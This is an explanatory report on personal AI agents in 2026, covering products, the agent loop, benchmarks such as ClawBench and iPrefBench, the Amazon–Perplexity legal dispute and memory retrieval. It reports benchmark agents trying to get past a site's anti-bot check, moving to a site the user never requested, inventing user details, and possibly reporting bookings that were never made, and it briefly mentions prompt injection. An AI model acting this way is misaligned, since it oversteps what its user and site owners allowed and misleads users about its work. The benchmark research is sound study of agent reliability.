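# Why personal AI agents still fall short: user understanding, memory and reliable task execution

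## The promise of a personal agent and the products of 2026

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, using that person's accounts, files and history. The person describes a result in ordinary language, and the agent works towards it. It can read a calendar, search a mailbox, fill in a web form or send a message. Engineers have pursued the idea since the 1980s, and in 2026 large companies released working versions to millions of people. But in ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks from November of that year, the best models fully completed only about six tasks in ten.

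The chat assistant is the product most similar to a personal agent, but it mainly answers questions and drafts text, leaving the user to act. Asked to "find a place for dinner with my friends and book it," a chat assistant can suggest restaurants, compare menus and draft an invitation. The user still has to find an evening that suits everyone, remember who is vegetarian, open the booking site, enter the date and number of guests, send the invitation and add the dinner to the calendar.

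A personal agent takes over most of that list. It can look up free evenings, search old messages for a restaurant a friend recommended, check for free tables, submit the booking and add the event to the calendar. The user says which friends to invite, decides anything the records don't settle, approves the booking and checks that it is right.

The same product can both answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* recommends the Chat mode for questions and the Work mode for tasks with several steps. In its example, the restaurant's email about a team dinner is in Gmail, the headcount and dietary restrictions are in the workplace messenger Slack, and Work combines them into a draft reply. The user still reviews and sends the reply. Both modes can use connected apps, so the distinction depends more on the kind of request than on the brand.

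### The idea before 2026

In 1987 Apple produced a short film, *Knowledge Navigator*, about a computer of the future. A professor talks to a bow-tied figure on a folding screen, who reads out his messages and appointments, finds journal articles from a vague description and helps him reach a colleague. A machine like that could have handled the whole dinner errand from half a spoken sentence. Apple staged the scenes with actors and had no working software.

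Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok, at the MIT Media Lab, built a far smaller system that did run. Their learning interface agents (1993) observed a person using one program, such as a meeting calendar, and stored each situation with the person's response. When a new invitation arrived, the agent predicted the user's response from the most similar stored situations. It also stored the user's corrections. Maes and Kozierok promised software that would adapt to its user without programming, but the agent needed a set of examples before it was useful, and it knew nothing outside its one program. It could have learned that its user declines dinners on Mondays, but it could not have looked for a restaurant. Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles addressed the related question of when such software should act and when it should ask the user.

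Siri began in 2010 as an independent iPhone app that could already book a table through OpenTable, an online reservation service. Apple bought the app's developer that year and built Siri into the iPhone in 2011. Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014. The makers of these voice assistants promised conversation, but the software sorted each utterance into one of many commands that programmers had prepared, then filled in blanks such as the time and the party size. It could handle "Book a table for four at seven" if a developer had prepared that command, but not "Dinner with my friends", because it had no way to work out who the friends were or what they would eat.

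Large language models removed most of the need for prepared commands, since a model can interpret a request in almost any wording and choose the steps itself. Turning that ability into a dependable product still took time. According to The Keyword, Apple demonstrated a version of Siri with access to personal messages and mail in 2024 and postponed it in March 2025. Apple announced its release on 14 September 2026.

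### The products in late 2026

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that has its own virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in a data centre) and keeps working after the user closes the app. People message it in the Muse app or in WhatsApp, and most uses are free. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. OpenClaw is an open-source program that owners install on their own machines and reach through messaging apps.

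Google sells Gemini Spark as part of its AI subscriptions. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) records that by mid-July Spark was available to Ultra subscribers in most countries, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Nigeria or the United Kingdom. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, introduced in July, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are mainly for office work such as spreadsheets and slides, but people can also use their connections to mail, calendars and websites for personal errands. Apple's rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, and Amazon's Alexa+ come with devices that people already own. iGeeksBlog's *Siri AI is finally here in iOS 27, but there’s a catch* reported that Siri AI arrived as a beta with a waiting list.

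Most of what follows comes from the makers' own pages. These are help pages from Google (*Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*), OpenAI (*Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*), Anthropic (*Get started with Claude Cowork*) and Amazon (*About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*), a set-up guide from OpenClaw, and a press release on Siri AI from Apple (2026).

| Product and maker | What it may access | What it keeps about the user | When it asks first |
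|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, Meta | Apps the user connects one by one; its own browser | Details from conversations, until the user tells it to forget them | Before sending an email or making a purchase |
| Gemini Spark, Google | Connected apps, signed-in websites, location | Chats, browser sign-ins and a personalisation feature called Personal Intelligence | Before messages, purchases, web forms and changes to data; before each browsing task |
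| ChatGPT Work, OpenAI | Connected apps, files, a browser in the cloud | ChatGPT's memory of chats and saved facts | Before bookings, payments and other steps that are hard to reverse |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic | Folders and services the user connects; a browser | Memory shared with Claude's chats | Depends on the mode; always before permanently deleting files |
| OpenClaw, OpenClaw | Commands and files on the owner's machine; messaging apps | Text files in a workspace folder | Depends on rules the owner sets |
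| Siri AI, Apple | Messages, mail, photos, the screen, participating apps | Conversation history across devices | Apple's press release gives no general rule |
| Alexa+, Amazon | Linked calendars and booking services | Earlier conversations and stated preferences | Before sharing profile details with a restaurant booking service |

How much of the dinner errand an agent can attempt depends on its access to reservation services. Spark has had a direct connection to OpenTable since July, and Alexa+ can reserve a table through services the user has linked. An agent without such a connection has to use a restaurant's website as a person would, and the site may block it. OpenAI warns that this can happen to ChatGPT's browser even when the same page opens normally for the user. Resy, another reservation service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according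 to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Siri AI can find the restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, but Apple's press release gives no example of it making a booking, so on this errand it is closer to the chat assistant.

The products also remember in different ways. Siri AI's personal context largely relies on searching existing records when the user makes a request. Muse stores information. In Meta's example, the agent recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner party invitations, even if the user mentioned them only once. ChatGPT does some of both. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved facts, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and describes a summary that the system keeps updating and the user can correct. OpenClaw keeps its memory in a handful of text files that the owner can open and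 edit.

Some makers also limit what the memory may hold. By default, Claude leaves out subjects such as health, and it never saves government ID or financial account numbers. A friend's nut allergy could count as health information, and Claude would then have to find it in a message or ask again before every dinner.

The makers take two approaches to asking for confirmation. Meta, Google and, for its cloud browser, OpenAI base it on the consequences of the action, so the agent asks before making a purchase but not before running a search. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* reports that Muse completes "low-risk" tasks without approval. Anthropic and OpenClaw leave more to the owner's settings. In Cowork's Manual mode, Claude asks before using any tool the user has not already approved. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions and stops those it judges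 unsafe, while Skip mode has almost no checks. Anthropic is making Auto the default on most plans, but advises users to watch closely or switch to Manual when a task involves money or messages sent in their name. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four similar settings for connected apps, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions".

ChatGPT's browser would therefore ask the user before making the same dinner booking, while Cowork's Auto mode could make it through a connected service without asking if the automated check found no risk. Amazon uses both approaches within one product family. Alexa+ confirms the details before it books a manicure, but a shopping feature called Auto-Buy purchases an item as soon as it reaches the user's set price, as Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported.

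All of this describes intended behaviour. Google and OpenAI both write that their agents are "designed to" ask, and Google adds that its safeguards do not guarantee protection. In a first-hand account for TechRadar, *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff reports that Muse found an important email he had missed, drafted a reply with him and sent it. His experience shows that the parts can work together, but systematic tests are needed to measure how often they do.

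### How an agent works, and how researchers test one

Each of these products is built around a model, a trained neural network that takes in text and often images and produces text. The model cannot open a calendar on its own, so the software around it, called the harness, supplies files, tools and memory and carries out the model's actions. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model returns a tool call, a structured request such as "search the calendar for Friday evening". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or a question for the user. Two products with the same model can perform differently if, for example, one harness offers a booking tool and the other only a browser.

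The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. For the dinner errand, it has to hold the request, the tool descriptions, every search result so far and whatever the harness has added about the user. Personal records fill it quickly. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) constructed digital histories for 200 test users from 30 days of social-media activity, each about 400,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Loading that much text for every request would be slow and expensive, and years of real mail and messages are longer still.

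Harnesses therefore use persistent memory, which is information about a user that they store outside the model between sessions and retrieve when needed. Persistent memory differs from the user model, which is what the agent believes about the user, including their habits and preferences, whether or not it is written down. For example, a memory may correctly record that the user went to a steakhouse in March, but the belief that the user likes steak is part of the user model and could be wrong if a colleague chose the restaurant.

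Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks, such as booking a restaurant, on a simulated iPhone with 26 imitation apps. The phone belongs to an invented person, Jordan Avery, whose history contains 3,051 past events. One request, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out details the agent needs. The restaurant is an inferable detail, because past reservations show which one is usual. The time and the number of guests are ask-only details, since only the user can supply them.

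A simulated user, a second language model with a hidden profile of Jordan Avery, answers the agent's questions in character. Ning and colleagues instructed it to answer only what the agent asks. In that respect the test is harder than real use, where a person asked for a time might also mention that there will be six guests.

Each task has a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for scoring the agent's attempt. Some criteria check the action itself (did the agent make a reservation?), and others check whether it suits this user (the right restaurant, time and party size). A judge model reviews the screenshots and the agent's actions and marks each criterion as passed or failed. This makes it practical to grade hundreds of long attempts, but the judge's mistakes affect the scores. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion. The best agent in the study, Claude Opus 5, fully succeeded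 on only 47.7% of the tasks, although it met 91.6% of the action criteria. Most of its failures were bookings, orders and messages that went through but were wrong for the user.

### The parts of the errand

With these terms, the dinner with friends divides into pieces that can fail separately:

1. The agent needs access to the calendar, to the messages in which the friends discussed Friday, and to a booking service that admits automated visitors.
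2. Its memory has to bring back, at the right moment, that one of the friends is vegetarian.
3. From past reservations it has to infer the price range and the part of town that the user would choose.
4. It has to notice that no record settles which friends the user means this time, and ask about that without asking about everything else.
5. An agent that offers help without a request might have seen the group's messages and proposed a table before the user thought of it, which some people would welcome and others would find intrusive.
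6. The search, the booking, the calendar entry and the invitation all have to succeed in one attempt, and again the next time.
7. If the booking page freezes after the agent has pressed "confirm", the agent has to find out whether a reservation exists before it makes a second one.
8. The agent can see private messages while it visits strangers' websites, so it needs permissions narrow enough to keep those messages private. It also has to withstand prompt injection, which is text in an email, file or web page that tries to make an agent follow someone other than its user.
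9. The user spends time connecting accounts, answering questions and checking the result, and may pay for a subscription, to avoid a booking that takes a few minutes by hand.

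## Tools and access to accounts

An agent can fail at an errand because a website blocks it, even if it chose every step correctly, or because it orders the wrong thing despite having full access. A better model helps only with the second problem, because the first depends on whether websites allow agents.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks for a haircut at a particular barber's on Thursday after work. The model has no information about when the user finishes work, so it first calls a tool to search the calendar for Thursday afternoon. The search returns a meeting that ends at 5:30.

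Given that result, the model chooses to open the barber's booking page, and the harness returns the page's text and a list of its buttons and fields. In a few more calls, the model selects "haircut", opens Thursday and gets back three free times: 5:15, 6:00 and 6:45. The first overlaps with the meeting, so the model clicks 6:00 and enters the user's name and phone number. Depending on the product and its settings, the agent may now ask the user to approve the booking. It then clicks "Book", receives a confirmation number and makes one last call to add the appointment to the calendar.

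The loop ends with a message telling the user that the haircut is booked, but nothing in the loop guarantees that this is true. If the barber's page had required a code from a text message and the model had missed that line, the model could have reported a booking that was never made.

### Programming interfaces and screen control

The agent searches the calendar and uses the booking page in different ways. The calendar has an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a company lets other programs send to its systems. To add the haircut, the harness sends one request with a title, a start time and an end time, and the calendar's server returns either the new entry or an error. Redesigning the calendar's web page does not affect this exchange. But the company decides which requests exist and who may send them. A booking system may let outside programs read a salon's opening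 hours but not book appointments, and many small businesses offer no API.

For the barber's page the agent needs screen control, operating a page or app by clicking and typing as a person would. The harness gives the model either a screenshot or the page's accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, links and fields that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind people. The model then outputs a command such as "click element 14". In principle the agent can use any page its user can, but it needs many more steps, and each one depends on how the page looks at that moment.

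*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how slow this is on real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, made a median of 64 tool calls in its successful attempts. Its median attempt, successful or not, lasted about ten minutes. People took about four and a half minutes to do the same tasks.

One task was to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle with four possible meeting times and invite four people. Qwen 3.5 switched to the month view because clicking through the calendar week by week would take too long, and it submitted the poll in under five minutes. GPT-5.4 could not select cells in the weekly grid, tried about a dozen scripts to get around the problem, and then stopped without finishing. Gemini 3 Flash sent a badly formed command, received an error, and then repeated the command more than a hundred times, adding "Inner" to the button's name each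 time. All three had produced a correct plan at the start. With a suitable API, the agent could have sent the four times in a single request.

### How ClawBench tests agents on live websites

Most earlier tests of browser agents used copies of websites or only asked the agent to find information. ClawBench has 153 everyday tasks, including purchases, reservations, job applications and reviews, on 144 live sites. To create the tasks, Zhang and colleagues asked participants which sites they regularly used and what they would want done there, then turned the suggestions into written instructions. Every agent worked for the same invented person, Alex Green, and had his address, résumé and email account, as well as a fake credit card. The instructions gave the agent full permission to act, told it not to ask questions and required it to do everything in the browser.

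When an agent is tested on live sites, a successful attempt would place a real order. To prevent this, a person first completed each task and identified the final request, the message from the browser to the website that would commit the action. During the agent's attempt, software in the browser monitored outgoing traffic, then captured and blocked that request. All earlier requests still reached the real website. When people tried all 153 tasks, the software blocked every final request and never blocked ordinary navigation.

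A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared the recording of the attempt and the contents of the blocked message with the person's version, and passed or failed the whole task. Because Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models being tested, Zhang and colleagues had people regrade two sets of attempts. The human graders agreed with the judge on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 85% of GPT-5.4's. They gave both models slightly higher scores than the judge had, so the judge doesn't appear to have inflated its own scores.

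The results from spring 2026, with the average cost of using the model and the median length of an attempt, were as follows.

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Minutes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 10 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 16 |
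| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 8 |

Sonnet 4.6 passed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks. GPT-5.4 scored low because it ended 85 of its 153 attempts itself, often after only a few tool calls. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and at least one model failed each of the others.

A second version of the test has 130 newer tasks and a stricter rule, under which an attempt succeeds only if the agent sends the final request and a judge confirms that its contents match the instruction. The best entry in the 11 May 2026 standings on the dataset's page, NAIL-Group's *ClawBench*, is GLM-5.1 in a harness called Hermes, with 18.5%. The public leaderboard, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, lists the same May figures for a different model and harness, Owl Alpha in OpenClaw, so it is uncertain which combination produced them. The dataset's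 page also lists GLM-5.1 in OpenClaw with no successes and no final requests in 130 tasks, which suggests a faulty set-up more than a weak model. ShellBench gives a better comparison of harnesses.

The tasks, most of the models and the rule for passing all changed between the two versions, so the fall from 33.3% to 18.5% does not mean that agents got worse. In the first version, an attempt could pass without a final request, for example if every earlier step was right but the site demanded a phone number at the end. The published scores add up to 215 passes, but only 111 attempts triggered the block on the final request, so at least 104 of the passes never reached that request. Neither table has a score for Claude Opus 5, the best model in iPrefBench, and the spring results probably understate what agents could do by the end of the year.

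### What stops an agent that has reasoned correctly

Many websites try to block automated visitors, mainly to prevent fraud, spam and bulk copying. They may show a CAPTCHA, a small test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, or look for signs of automation in how a visitor behaves. Agents' behavior makes them easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that their agents left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with around 200 for people, and never moved the mouse pointer across the page.

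In one attempt, GLM-5 had to find a one-bedroom apartment in Toronto on the property site Zillow and apply to rent it. The site required it to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. The agent held the button for three seconds and failed. It correctly concluded that the page was designed to stop automated browsers, then tried simulated touches, which also failed. It then went to another rental site, which the user had not requested, and stopped after typing in a search. Lack of access caused the first failure, but the agent could have reported the problem to the user instead of switching sites.

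Logins are another common obstacle. An agent needs a password or a browser where the user is already signed in. Even then, a site may send a two-factor code, a one-time number used to check that the visitor also has access to the account holder's phone or email. An agent with access to the user's email can read a code sent there, but a code sent by text message usually requires the user, who may be in a meeting or asleep. Crunchyroll, Asana and several other sites in ClawBench required a code, an email check or billing details at the last step.

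The test understates some of these barriers and overstates others. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that required a phone code or an identity document, though such checks are common in banking and government services. But each attempt started in a new browser with no history or saved logins, whereas the user of a real product can sign in once and take over when a CAPTCHA appears.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

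A website's owner can also forbid agents. Resy, for example, has threatened to delete accounts. The dispute that has gone furthest in court is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet web browser has a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account.

Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself. Browsers send websites a short label called a user-agent string, and according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter at the end of October that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity called the demand bullying and a threat to users' choice, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,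 the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

The courts disagreed about whose permission an agent needs. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if the customer had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order within days and overturned it on 4 August.

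The appeals court based its reasoning on how the agent works. Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the agent relies on the user's direction and cannot operate wholly independently. On this view, the customer visits Amazon with Perplexity's help, and Perplexity itself probably does not "access" Amazon's computers in the legal sense. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no general rule for agents.

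Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled to set terms for agents that might do damage in their systems (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

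By then Amazon had also blocked Meta's agent, Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions of use those customers had accepted. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the shopping pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment details. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

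The ruling on Comet may not help Meta much. Muse browses from a computer in Meta's data centre, so it is harder to argue that only the customer is visiting the shop. The appeals court also lifted an order against Perplexity without requiring Amazon to give agents access.

### Is access the main limit?

Cases like these support the view that narrow access limits personal agents more than a lack of intelligence does. No improvement in reasoning would give Muse access to Amazon's shop, and the dinner errand can fail because one reservation service blocks automated visitors.

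ClawBench allows a rough test of this view, because all eight models used the same harness, the same kind of browser and the same personal details. At least one model passed 85 of the 153 tasks, so agents could use the websites in those tasks. Sonnet 4.6 passed 51 tasks, which means it failed at least 34 that another model completed. Some of those failures may be bad luck, since a site can show a CAPTCHA on one visit and not on the next. But an agent that passed all 85 tasks would have scored 55.6% without any website changing its rules. The 68 tasks that no model passed are harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues found bot defences, last-minute verification and agents drifting to the wrong site among them, but did not count how often each caused a failure.

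In a sample of 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures, some of which had more than one cause, bot defences played a part in eight and trouble at login or sign-up in five. The other causes were mostly the agent's own mistakes. In seven attempts it stopped before the final button, in four it chose the wrong version of a product, in three it got stuck in a loop, and in two it invented details, such as a phone number that Alex Green did not have.

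Even this division doesn't fit every case neatly. In one of the login cases, on the grocery site Instacart, the agent entered its email address and then stopped. In one of the wrong-product cases, the user had asked for one 20-piece box of chicken nuggets and the agent put exactly that in the basket, but the person who did the task first had chosen two boxes of ten.

If the sample is typical, access barriers explain at most half of Sonnet 4.6's failures. Removing them all would raise its score from 33% to about 67% if every blocked attempt then succeeded, or to about 50% if blocked attempts succeeded only as often as unblocked ones.

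The second version of the test supports the same conclusion. The best entry reached the final request in 63 of 130 tasks, but only 24 of those requests had the right contents. In the other 39, the website didn't block the agent, but the agent submitted something wrong. iPrefBench uses imitation apps, so no company blocks the agent, yet the best agent fully succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks.

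Access was therefore a large part of the problem in spring 2026, but probably not most of it. Its share may well grow, because newer models make fewer mistakes, while CAPTCHAs and bans stop good and poor agents alike. Amazon's block on Muse also came after these tests. More reliable agents might persuade some website owners to relax their restrictions, since Amazon told the court that it fears agents doing damage. But reliability would not settle Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shop, because a reliable agent can still go straight to the item its user wants.

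## Memory of the user

Even when an agent can access all of a user's accounts, its model starts each task with no information about that user. To plan a dinner with friends, for example, the agent needs persistent memory, which must retrieve the note that one friend is vegetarian and discard it if that friend has started eating meat again.

### The memory pipeline

Persistent memory works in five steps. The harness chooses what to record, stores it, retrieves it when a task seems to need it, places it in the context window, and later revises or deletes it.

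An agent can't retrieve a fact that its harness never recorded, so recording limits every later step. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes only during a conversation, and it relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". If a user mentioned while choosing a wine that a friend had given up meat, ChatGPT probably wouldn't have saved it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in 2025 and expanded in June 2026, that goes through past chats and writes memories from them without being asked. According to the website Glasp, the 2024 system succeeded 41.5% of the time on OpenAI's own test of factual recall, while the 2026 system succeeded 82.8% of the time and so still failed about one time in six.

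The simplest way for a harness to store what it has chosen is to keep the raw message. Mem0, a memory system that developers add to their own agents, extracts short facts from conversations. Memobase, a similar system, fills in a structured profile, and OpenClaw writes text files. Shorter notes take up less of the context window, but shortening can remove the condition that made a note true. A summary might turn "book it without asking me if it's under £40 a head" into "book restaurants without asking".

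Next, the harness has to add the note to the model's context window. It can add a short file whole. If the store is larger, it adds only a few entries that seem relevant to the current request.

Researchers have paid less attention to the last step, revising and deleting. In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (2026), the podcaster Conor Bronsdon, whose newsletter was sponsored by a memory company, cites a 2026 survey of 435 papers that reached this conclusion. Bronsdon also describes using an agent that, two weeks after getting persistent memory, reported that a vendor approval was still pending, although Bronsdon had cleared it a week earlier.

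### How retrieval picks a note

Most memory systems search by similarity of meaning. An embedding model, which is a small neural network, turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, if one pictures each list as an arrow. One widely used model produces 384 numbers for each text. When the user makes a request, the harness computes an embedding for the request as well and compares it with every stored note by cosine similarity:

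similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

Here q is the embedding of the request and m is the embedding of the note. To get q · m, the harness multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. |q| and |m| are the lengths of the two arrows. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The harness ranks the notes by this score and puts the top k, for example five or ten, into the context window.

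Suppose the user asks "What does Sam eat?" and the store holds three notes. If we invent embeddings of three numbers each, and the question's is (3, 4, 0), the scores are as follows.

| Note | Written | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sam is vegetarian and doesn't eat meat." | March 2025 | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| "Sam's sister eats at the Thai place on Fridays." | June 2025 | (0, 5, 0) | 0.80 |
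| "Ordered the chicken. Says the veggie phase is over. (Sam)" | September 2026 | (0, 4, 3) | 0.64 |

For the first note, q · m is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. If k is 1, the model receives only the outdated note. If k is 2, it also receives the irrelevant note about Sam's sister. It receives the current note only if k is 3, along with the outdated note that contradicts it. The formula doesn't include dates, so being newer doesn't raise a note's score.

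*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often a search ranks an outdated fact above the current one, using real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The store held every version of each fact, about two on average. On 468 questions about the current facts, cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time and the current one 46% of the time, which is close to picking a version at random. A keyword search did slightly worse.

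### Old facts that outlive a change

The simplest fix is to take the most similar notes and put the newest first. In Murshed's test, re-sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46%. But the older version was still in the results. When Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), read the top five results, its share of correct answers fell from 56% before the re-sorting to 33% after it. A second model, GLM-4.6, improved only from 61% to 68%. Two other fixes worked much better. Showing the year beside each statement brought both models to about 95%, and overwriting the old statement when a new one arrived brought them to about 97% without any dates.

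Overwriting depends on recognising that two notes describe the same fact. A method that compared embeddings to find the old entry returned the current version first for 86% of questions when every sentence repeated the person's full name. This fell to 51% when later sentences used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. Personal conversation is probably harder still, since the user may call Sam "my flatmate" or just "he".

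Some software identifies outdated facts but doesn't use that information when it searches. Graphiti, a system that stores facts as a network of linked entries, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid. Its default search doesn't use those marks, and on a sample of 150 facts it returned the current version first only 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to use the marks, the figure was 83%.

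An outdated memory reduces accuracy more than an irrelevant one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when its context held the current fact and some unrelated memories. Replacing one unrelated memory with an outdated version of the fact reduced the number of correct answers to 33, even though the current fact was still there and the prompt gave the order of events. The newer Qwen3 fell only from 100% to 88%, so better models may solve part of this problem without changes to the memory.

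An agent can do worse with memory than without it. According to *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), memory does net harm when ξ × η is greater than b, where ξ is the chance that a search returns an outdated value, η is the chance that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit of the memories that are still correct. If half of all searches return an outdated value and the agent follows it 60% of the time, outdated notes spoil 30% of the tasks, so the correct notes would have to rescue more than 30% for memory to help overall.

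Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of outdated notes in a simulation where the correct way to use a tool suddenly reversed. After the reversal, an agent without memory succeeded 31% of the time, and one that kept every note succeeded 21% of the time. An agent using their method, which counts how often new evidence supports or contradicts a note and withdraws notes that fail too often, succeeded 95% of the time. However, a fixed program made the decisions in place of a language model, and the simulation labelled each piece of evidence with the fact it concerned. The result shows how outdated notes do harm, but not how often this happens in a real product.

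OpenAI's background process handles outdated notes well when they contain a date. It can rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" because the date has passed. A note about Sam's diet has no such date, so the system has to come across evidence of the change and connect it with the old note.

### Recall at the volume of a real life

Tests so far use small memory stores. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MEMARENA*, estimate that a person says or hears around 10,000 tokens of conversation a day, which adds up to a million in just over three months. To test memory at that scale, they simulated a community of 50 people for 15 days. The simulated people had jobs, routines and friends, met or messaged each other, and talked to their own assistants. Each assistant received only the conversations its owner took part in or witnessed, about 24,100 tokens a day and 360,000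 in all.

The simulator recorded who said what to whom, and Zhang and Ma used this record to build 1,523 test questions. For recall questions, the assistant had to fill in missing words from a conversation or give its circumstances, such as who first mentioned Alice's medical appointment and when. For reasoning questions, it had to determine what Alice had said, or whether she had changed the date after telling Bob. Other questions tested whether it would admit not knowing something, or keep a friend's secret from someone who shouldn't know it.

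Five open models, small enough to run on a home computer, each answered these questions with five kinds of memory. "Plain context" means conversation history without any search. "Correct sessions" means the model received exactly the conversations that contained the answer, which no real system can guarantee. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two largest models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

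| Memory | Recall, 8B model | Recall, 32B model | Reasoning, 8B model | Reasoning, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | 30.9 | 36.8 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Memobase (extracted profile) | 36.7 | 40.2 | 19.9 | 16.0 |
| Keyword search | 61.9 | 61.5 | 36.4 | 40.1 |
| MemSearch (searchable text of the conversations) | 58.8 | 62.3 | 41.1 | 45.5 |
| Correct sessions | 77.7 | 76.8 | 58.6 | 70.0 |

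The choice of memory system mattered more than model size. Replacing Memobase with MemSearch raised both of the 8B model's scores by more than 20 points, whereas moving from the 8B to the 32B model with MemSearch added about four. Memobase did badly because its profiles discarded most details of who said something and when. In the dinner errand, such a profile might keep "Sam is vegetarian" but lose that Sam's ex said so two years ago.

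The hardest questions drew on several conversations. The 32B model answered 54% of them when given the correct sessions. Zhang and Ma tried several other search methods with all five models, and the best combination reached 12.8%. A likely reason is that a search for "Friday dinner" finds the messages that mention it but misses a later "can't make it after all, sorry".

The simulation differs from real life in ways that could raise or lower the scores. Its messages are about three times as long as real ones and contain questions four times as often. The models are also far weaker than those in commercial agents. A stronger model would probably make better use of the correct sessions, as the 32B model did on the reasoning questions, but it would still need a search that finds them.

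### Learning how a user wants to be treated

Users also have preferences about how the agent behaves. One person wants a two-line answer and no reminders, while another wants every step explained. People rarely state such preferences as rules. Instead, they complain about a reminder or don't object to a shortcut, and the agent has to infer from these reactions a preference it can apply next time.

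*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called MemPABench. It has four simulated users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with names and workplaces changed so that a model could not recognise them. Each user has settings for 14 kinds of agent behaviour, such as how much the agent explains, how it asks for missing information and how readily it acts alone. Each kind has one setting for work and one for personal life, 28 in total per user, and the two differ in about a third of cases.

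The agent worked with each user through 99 sessions over four simulated months. In 94 of them, it used software tools for tasks such as scheduling and messaging, and a simulated user reacted to its behavior without ever naming the setting. In the other five, something went wrong and the user changed a preference. For example, a user might start insisting on confirmation after the agent sent a message too early. Short test sessions then required the agent to choose a setting, with access to earlier conversations only through its memory.

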